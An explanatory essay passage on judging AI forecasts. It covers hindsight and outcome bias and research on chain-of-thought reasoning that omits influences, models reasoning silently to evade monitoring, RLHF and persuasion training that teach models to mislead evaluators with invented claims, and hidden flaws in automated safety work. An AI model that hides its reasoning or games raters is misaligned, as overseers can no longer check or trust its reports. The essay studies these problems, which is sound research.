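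Removing an article changed the model's predicted probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does when the model answers the same question twice. In these cases, a reader comparing the reasoning with and without the article would have seen little sign that removing it had changed the probability.

Some of the 107 may be false alarms. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important change in the argument. They also averaged only three runs for each version, so some of the five-point shifts may have been due to chance.

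The model's reasoning was much more likely to disclose the influence of evidence that the researchers added. For each of 489 questions, they inserted a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. In 81% of cases, the article swayed the forecast and the reasoning cited it. In another 15%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast was not swayed. The article swayed the forecast without appearing in the reasoning in only 12 cases. A citation therefore often identified what had influenced the forecast, but a reader would still have had to discover that the article was false. According to Sarfati and colleagues, the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence.

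The researchers also tested how much of a forecast exists before the model writes any reasoning. They made a larger version of the model answer immediately, and on the main set of test questions its answer matched its usual one 67% of the time. Its confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

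So the reasoning was often closer to defending an answer than searching for one. The stated reasons could still be true, because the model processes the articles before it starts to write and may have evaluated the evidence by then, much as a doctor can recognise an illness at a glance and explain the diagnosis afterwards. But a long chain of thought is weak evidence that the model compared the alternatives carefully.

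Some of the missing information was still inside the model. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to estimate whether its answer was correct. When they added or removed an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. To use a probe, a reviewer would need access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial AI systems don't have.

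These were small models, and stronger ones can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

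In one test, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

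The trend may continue as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to their design have the same effect.

These results make it less safe to assume that a strong model needs to write down the considerations that matter. They don't show that AI forecasters hide their reasons, since solving a mathematics problem silently is different from forecasting. The reviewer of the cold forecast can check the rationale's claims about the number of cold viruses and the ultraviolet trial. But both claims could be true, and good reasons for a low forecast, without being the reasons the AI said 7%.

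## Judging a prediction after the outcome is known

Suppose the number of colds in the US has halved by 2040. A reviewer who rereads the AI's 7% forecast may feel that anyone could have seen the halving coming, or may conclude from the halving that the AI's research was poor. The first reaction is *hindsight bias*, which is overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was. The second is *outcome bias*, which is judging a decision or forecast by how it turned out instead of by what its maker could have known at the time. A reviewer can avoid hindsight bias and still show outcome bias, by remembering that a halving had looked very unlikely and blaming the AI anyway.

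### How knowing the outcome changes the odds people remember

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the chances of four possible endings. One group didn't know how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different ending had happened. Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average of 34%, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who didn't know the ending and 38% among those who believed, wrongly, that the Gurkhas had won. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but their estimates for the ending they had been told were still too high.

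People also misremember their own forecasts. For *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Among students asked after three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias.

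The average effect is moderate, at d = 0.39 in a meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues (2004), a little below the figure for repetition. With an effect of that size, about 61% of the time a random person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a random person who doesn't.

Learning an outcome should change some beliefs. A student who learns that the British won may reasonably conclude that British artillery mattered more than the account suggested, but would be mistaken to think that this was clear beforehand.

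The main problem for someone overseeing an AI is that its best forecasts no longer look valuable once the outcome is known. Suppose an AI gives an event a 40% chance when the reviewer would have said 10%, and the event happens. The AI's Brier score is 0.36 and the reviewer's would have been 0.81. But if the reviewer now remembers thinking 35%, that imagined forecast scores 0.42, and the AI seems to have added almost nothing.

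### Blaming the forecaster for bad luck

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision as better when the man survived than when he died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected their own ratings.

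The severity of an outcome can affect how experts judge decisions in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers made a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

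If an AI gives each of 100 unrelated events a well-calibrated 7% chance, about seven of them should happen. If a reviewer treats each of those seven as a failure, the developer has a reason to make the AI say 30% instead, so that it never looks badly wrong. That change would make the forecasts worse, raising the average Brier score from about 0.07 to 0.12.

Outcome bias can also make a forecaster look good. In the Millennium Prize interview, the Forecasting Research Institute asked Mayland whether the question was hard to forecast. Mayland said he would have a better answer in 2030 or 2040, and that if he was right, "I guess it wasn't that hard." But a forecaster can be right about a hard question by luck and for the wrong reasons.

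### The Millennium Prize forecast

AI has now solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, so the 5% forecast on them is a good test of both biases. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the second, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and announced it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

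The original forecast is hard to trace. Alexander says only that top human and AI forecasters made it "earlier this summer", and gives no link or exact wording.

Other forecasts are on record with their wording. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people answered a stricter question, which requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

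| Forecasters | What they forecast | Median or individual forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps, by 2027, 2030 and 2040 | 10%, 20%, 60% |
| Mayland | Same question as LEAP | 2%, 40%, 80% |
| Metaculus, by June 2026 | An AI working independently solves one, with a published proof | December 2035 |
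| Top forecasters, according to Alexander | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

These forecasts can't all be graded on the same event. The LEAP question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize. Many LEAP panelists with low forecasts pointed to the institute's two-year wait, which they thought ruled out 2027 and nearly ruled out 2030 whatever AI could do. A reviewer who now treats their low forecasts as doubts about AI would wrongly fault some of them for taking the institute's rules into account. The wait can't account for the AI researchers' median of 2054.

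### What one surprise shows

A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. How much that should lower a reviewer's trust depends on how the reviewer came to look at the forecast.

Suppose the reviewer is 80% sure that the forecasters are well calibrated. The alternative is that they underestimate AI, and that events they call 5% likely really happen 30% of the time. If the reviewer picked the question in advance and the event happened, the chance that the forecasters are well calibrated becomes

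0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 40%

That is a big drop for one outcome. But people usually hear about a forecast because it failed. Suppose the forecasters had given 5% to each of twenty unrelated events, and the reviewer learned only that at least one had happened. There was a 64% chance of this if the forecasters were well calibrated, and it was almost certain if they weren't. The reviewer's trust should fall only from 80% to 72%. The Millennium forecast is between these two cases, because it was an important question before anyone knew the answer, but Alexander chose it as an example of a failure.

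The Riemann proof adds less evidence than an independent second surprise would, because whatever made AI good enough to solve one famous problem in September probably also helped with the other in November.

### What a run of misses shows

A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence than a single miss. If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated, about half the results should fall above them. If the questions were unrelated, ten results would all fall above their medians by luck once in 1,024 tries. But if all ten depended entirely on how fast AI improves, this would happen half the time, because one surprise about that speed would move all ten results together.

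Todd found many misses of this kind. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Problem being solved by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

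Because these misses are related, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Stronger evidence is that, according to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year. After one bad year they could have adjusted, and a forecaster who has adjusted enough should be about as likely to miss high as low the next time. Todd gives two mistakes behind his early forecasts. He gave too much weight to the chance that a recent speed-up would fade, and he didn't fully appreciate that on the curve these benchmarks follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts were more accurate once he had corrected both.

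Other forecasts overestimated progress or were mostly accurate. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on 2025 benchmarks related to AI research. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

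So a reviewer has grounds to raise the same forecasters' next forecast of AI's mathematical ability, but much weaker grounds to distrust what they say about cold viruses. The Millennium miss also doesn't show that specialists would have done better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

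### Why the proofs may now seem inevitable

AI's success on Navier–Stokes is easy to explain now that it has happened. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its FrontierMath scores were climbing. A reader who knows this may wonder how anyone could have given it a 5% chance of success.

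What people wrote before the outcome was known is a useful check on hindsight. LEAP's panelists knew about the Olympiad medals, and some thought the medals showed rapid progress. Others objected that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium Problem can take up a career. One panelist quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. As late as June 2026, three months before the proof, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) presented new results as a challenge to AI's promise on fluid equations and a sign of "a more human path forward".

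Those doubts were reasonable but wrong. Someone who remembers only the evidence that favored the actual result will underestimate how impressive it was to predict that result. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The panelists who gave high forecasts weren't necessarily better reasoners. Many relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Problem and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland says this remark influenced his forecast more than anything else. An AI from OpenAI solved the problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, about twenty months after the remark. The remark was some evidence that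 the problem was within reach, but it doesn't prove that company announcements are reliable, because a different company solved the problem.

### Writing the forecast down

The simplest remedy for a distorted memory is a written record. If Fischhoff and Beyth's students had kept their answers, they could have looked them up. The record has to be made before the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that if a benchmark's makers didn't collect human forecasts at the time, nobody can collect them later. A reviewer should also write down their own probability before seeing the AI's. Otherwise they can't tell later whether the AI's prediction added anything to what they already knew.

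The 2026 Nobel Prizes show why it is useful to record forecasts before the outcome is known. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system whose developers posted its forecasts on X before each announcement. Francis Halzen won the physics prize for work on the IceCube neutrino observatory, and Navi Pillay won the peace prize. Neither the AI systems in the comparison nor the prediction market Kalshi had given either winner a meaningful chance, although Halzen can seem an obvious choice to someone who has just read about IceCube.

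The record should also include the exact question, as the untraceable 5% shows, and the reasons for the prediction. Anyone who didn't know about the two-year rule would think Mayland's 2% was a terrible forecast of AI's abilities.

Recording a prediction does much less to reduce outcome bias. A reviewer who can see that the AI's recorded prediction was "7%" can still blame the AI when colds halve.

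### Hiding the outcome from the grader

Telling people to ignore the outcome isn't enough. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Others read that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

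Hiding the outcome from graders works better, because then it can't sway them. An organisation could have one person remove the result from each file and another grade the rationale on what was known at the time. This is harder with famous events, since every grader in December 2026 will know the outcome of a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis. For these, the grader could assess the forecast before the question resolves and seal the grade.

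But a grader who doesn't know the outcome must again judge how the rationale reads. In the old forecasting tournament, such ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of single forecasts. Hiding the outcome keeps luck from affecting the grade, but it also removes the only direct evidence of accuracy. Blind grading is therefore best for specific questions, such as whether the AI misread a trial or overlooked an obvious source.

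### Explaining the opposite outcome

A reviewer who knows the outcome can try to explain how things could have gone the other way. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) tested this in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. People read about scientific experiments and estimated how likely an initial result was to recur if the researchers repeated the experiment. Those who knew the initial result were more confident that it would recur than those who only imagined getting it. When people also had to say how they would have explained the opposite result, the difference shrank but didn't disappear.

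For Navier–Stokes, the reviewer would explain why 2026 might have ended without a proof. For example, the agents might have run for 88 hours and found nothing, and OpenAI might have stopped paying. The exercise resembles the reversal test, but the reviewer now has to argue against something that really happened.

Asking people for too many ways an outcome could have been different can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. Thinking of ten was hard, and people who tried became more convinced that the real ending had been inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched, much as readers take easy reading as a sign of truth. Asking for one or two good alternatives is probably enough.

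Forecasters can do something similar in advance with a *pre-mortem*, in which they imagine that their forecast has failed and ask why. In his pre-mortem on the Millennium question, Mayland gave two possible reasons. AI might find the problems easier than people do, or he might have believed too much hype. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress. His note is useful now because he wrote it before anyone knew the answer.

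### Outcome bias in AI judges

Using a language model as the grader doesn't necessarily help. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge medical cases. The models called the same emergency treatment inappropriate 85% of the time if the patient later died, and 0% if the patient recovered. Wang and Redelmeier call this hindsight bias, though it is closer to what Baron and Hershey call outcome bias.

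Both models are long out of date, and current ones may do better. A developer can check by giving an AI judge the same forecast and rationale twice, in separate conversations, once with a report that the event happened and once with a report that it didn't. If the judge has been told to grade only the reasoning, the two grades should match. Even if the outcome is deleted from the prompt, the judge may have learned it in training, as a forecasting model may have when it is tested on past events. Developers can avoid that problem by using invented events or questions that resolved after the judge's knowledge cutoff.

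## What happens when models are optimised to convince

In the old forecasting tournament, people's ratings of a rationale correlated at .07 with the accuracy of the forecast, and the score fitted to past results correlated at .23. The forecasters were competing on accuracy, not ratings. An AI developer might *optimise* for ratings by having an AI write many forecasts and keeping the one with the highest rating, or by training the AI to write forecasts that raters like. Either method can make a rating less informative than it was for ordinary forecasts.

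### Choosing the highest-rated forecast

Suppose an AI writes 100 forecasts and the developer keeps only the one whose rationale gets the highest rating, a method called *best-of-n selection*. For simplicity, assume that ratings and accuracy both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that average accuracy rises linearly with the rating.

The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between rating and accuracy is r, the expected accuracy of the highest-rated of 100 forecasts is r × 2.51 standard deviations above average, which is 0.18 for a correlation of .07 and 0.58 for .23.

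| Forecasts to choose from | Average rating of the winner | Gain in accuracy if r = .07 | Gain in accuracy if r = .23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Choosing by rating helps only a little in this example. With a correlation of .07, the top-rated forecast would be less accurate than the average forecast about 43% of the time, compared with 28% for a correlation of .23. Writing ten times as many forecasts, 1,000 instead of 100, would add only 0.05.

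A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the improvement was much larger, because the winning rationale's rating is 2.5 standard deviations above average. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of .62 between length and rating, so the winner would also be about 1.6 standard deviations longer than average. Choosing by rating would therefore increase length about nine times as much as accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

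The real gain could be even smaller, because the example assumes that ratings are equally informative at every level. In the tournament, ratings had no detectable relationship with accuracy among the top third of rationales, and the highest-rated of 100 rationales will almost always come from that third.

A large pool is also more likely to include a rare output that fools the rater. Suppose one rationale in a hundred contains an invented statistic so impressive that the rationale always gets the top rating. The chance of seeing at least one is 2% if a developer compares two rationales and 63% if they compare 100.

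An inaccurate rating isn't always harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. The order of the outputs is still right, so choosing the top one works as well as it would with a perfect score. Selection goes wrong when the highest-rated outputs are the ones the rater has overrated.

### How training differs from selection

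Selection can only return an output the AI could already have written, and choosing the best of 100 makes any particular output at most 100 times as likely as before. Training changes the AI itself, so outputs it would almost never have written can become typical. The correlation between ratings and accuracy, which the table treats as fixed, can then fall.

Suppose the correlation between the ratings of rationales and the accuracy of their forecasts starts at .23. During training, the AI learns a trick, such as quoting an impressive but irrelevant figure, that adds three standard deviations to a rationale's rating. If it uses the trick in half its forecasts, much of the variation in ratings comes from the trick, and the correlation drops to .13. If the forecasts that use the trick are also less accurate than the others, by 0.4 standard deviations, the correlation becomes −.04. A developer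 who picked the higher-rated of two forecasts would then do slightly worse, on average, than one who chose at random.

Tricks and accuracy could go together in this way if the AI relied on tricks mainly when it had little evidence. Neither the developer nor the AI has to intend this.

Optimising an AI's written instructions, instead of the AI itself, can also make its output more convincing without making it more correct. Wahi describes a system for identifying defects, in which an AI judge checked whether the rationales met the judge's standard. A change to the instructions made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

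### An experiment on misled evaluators, and its faults

In the widely cited paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect on people. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

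For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They based one on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of chatbot users who had compared answers from different models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. They had noticed that people usually check programs with only two or three simple tests.

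People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
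|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but people approved of them more often. The last column, the *false positive rate*, covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators did worse than chance.

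The evaluators spent about as long on the outputs from after training, so they hadn't stopped trying, but those outputs were harder to judge. Before training, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

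Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this work but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

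The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model learned to give one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

They then corrected one of the three setups, the reading task that used chatbot users' preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original study. This experiment therefore did not support the claim that RLHF raises ratings without improving correctness. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes,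 accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model, because real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes. They also said that popular training software often cuts text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the paper mentions neither choice, although it presents the setup as standard practice.

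The finding that human evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but it supports a narrower claim. The reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could improve its reward only by arguing better. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The corrected experiment doesn't show this either, because it didn't include human evaluators. Even if a model learns to be right more often, it could also learn to argue better for the answers it still gets wrong.

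In one way, a forecast about 2040 is more like the faulty experiment than the corrected one, because raters can't reward an AI for being right about it. But raters can check some of the forecast's evidence, and the AI can read all of that evidence instead of a tenth of it. Training on ratings could therefore improve the forecast in ways that raters can check, while making the rest more convincing than it should be.

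### Training a model to move a juror

A newer experiment avoids the problem of missing text, though its judges are AI models instead of people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in cases taken from real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had three messages to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was also given a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it invented. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, its only reward was the change in the juror's estimated chance of conviction.

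With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smallest model acting as prosecutor raised the figure by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it, to an average of about 96%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they tried to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice, though they had not trained on either task.

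Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward didn't depend on whether the methods were honest, so training could favour whichever methods the model found first. Making the model better at detecting invented claims didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, penalties for misconduct and a few honest examples to learn from.

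These prosecutors were trained only to persuade, which is a harsher test than RLHF, where raters usually want the answer to be right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a test closer to ordinary practice, in which more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by less.

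Showing an AI's forecast to a second AI judge may not solve the problem. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained to persuade one other Llama model also became better at persuading models from Mistral and Alibaba. The judges may share weaknesses, or the model may have learned to make better arguments.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

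*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested both selection and training on people. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also had an AI with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of .84 on a sample).

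One method was a form of best-of-n selection. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. For two open models from Meta, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

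The effect was smaller for leading commercial models, at about 0.6 points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to select from. This fits the idealised example, where selection gains little when the candidates are nearly alike.

Other methods had larger effects on accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't explained all the differences between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

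The false claims look like a by-product of saying more, and probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims best predicted persuasion, and false claims had no additional effect once the analysis accounted for that number.

In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. People in those conditions heard about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, but also nearly 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. A rater who likes facts, as the tournament's raters did, could easily prefer the conversation with more claims.

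Optimising for persuasion doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though the most effective methods usually did. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models' claims became 4.9 points more accurate, but the models became no more persuasive.

The study has limits as evidence about forecasts. Political opinions don't resolve as true or false, so it could measure only the accuracy of the supporting claims. Also, the AI's task was to persuade people, while an AI forecaster is normally instructed to be accurate.

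### Explanations that increase reliance

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people read short descriptions of people and used AI predictions to decide whether each person earned above a certain income or, in another version, whether each student had passed a class. The correct answers were known, and GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

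The explanations did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions. They did increase *reliance*, or how often people followed the AI's prediction, though the increase was clearly significant only for neutral explanations. Participants relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

The published analysis of right and wrong predictions, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance, suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. When people saw only a prediction, they followed the AI noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made that difference smaller, even though participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

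Extra reliance on a mostly correct AI should still help a little. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. For explanations to bring no benefit, they would have to increase reliance on wrong predictions more than twice as much as on right ones.

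Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive didn't increase reliance the most, perhaps because participants noticed the exaggerated language. This is somewhat reassuring about models that are simply told to be persuasive. But these explanations weren't selected for their effect on readers, as replies were with Hackenburg's reward model. Selecting or training on people's reactions would filter out language that puts them off.

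### How training shifts probabilities

None of these experiments trained an AI on ratings of its forecasts. The closest evidence comes from *OptimismBench*, in which Cho and Koshiyama checked whether a model's probabilities for a plan's success and failure added up to 100%. They also compared eleven models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a developer makes an assistant from a model that continues text. Post-training usually combines learning from preferences with other methods.

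The table gives the average total for some of the models.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 66% | 107% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97% | 112% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 88% | 79% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 116% | 100% |

The total rose for all four of Meta's Llama models and fell for all five of Alibaba's Qwen models. The change made some models more consistent and others less. Training a model to be an assistant can therefore shift its probabilities in either direction, which seems to depend on how the developer does it. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta rewarded helpfulness more and Alibaba rewarded truthfulness more, but they haven't tested this.

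These totals don't measure accuracy, since the plans were invented and had no outcomes. A model could give an event that almost never happens a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, and still score perfectly. The comparison is also uncertain for two of the Llama models, because before post-training they gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 in its instructions that AI systems are often too optimistic, and asked it to correct for this. Its estimates fell by an average of 3.6 points, which removed only about a third of the excess.

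### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this worry to research on AI safety. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do much of the work to make later, more capable AIs safe. People would then have to judge an overall safety assessment, a kind of forecast that estimates the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

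Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Parts of the work depend on judgement, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about how an AI will behave in the real world, and people make systematic mistakes in these judgements. If developers train the AI on human feedback, the training discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the others, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them.

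Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 analyses and 400 contain a serious flaw. A reviewer notices 200 of the flaws and accepts every analysis that seems sound. After the AI is trained on these decisions, the reviewer would notice only 20 of those 200 flaws. Training might have fixed the other 180, or it might have fixed 90 and made 90 harder to see.

| | Before training | After training, all 180 fixed | After training, 90 fixed and 90 hidden |
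|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses | 600 | 780 | 690 |
| Flaws the reviewer notices | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws the reviewer misses | 200 | 200 | 290 |
| Share of flaws noticed | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| Share of accepted analyses with a flaw | 25% | 20% | 30% |

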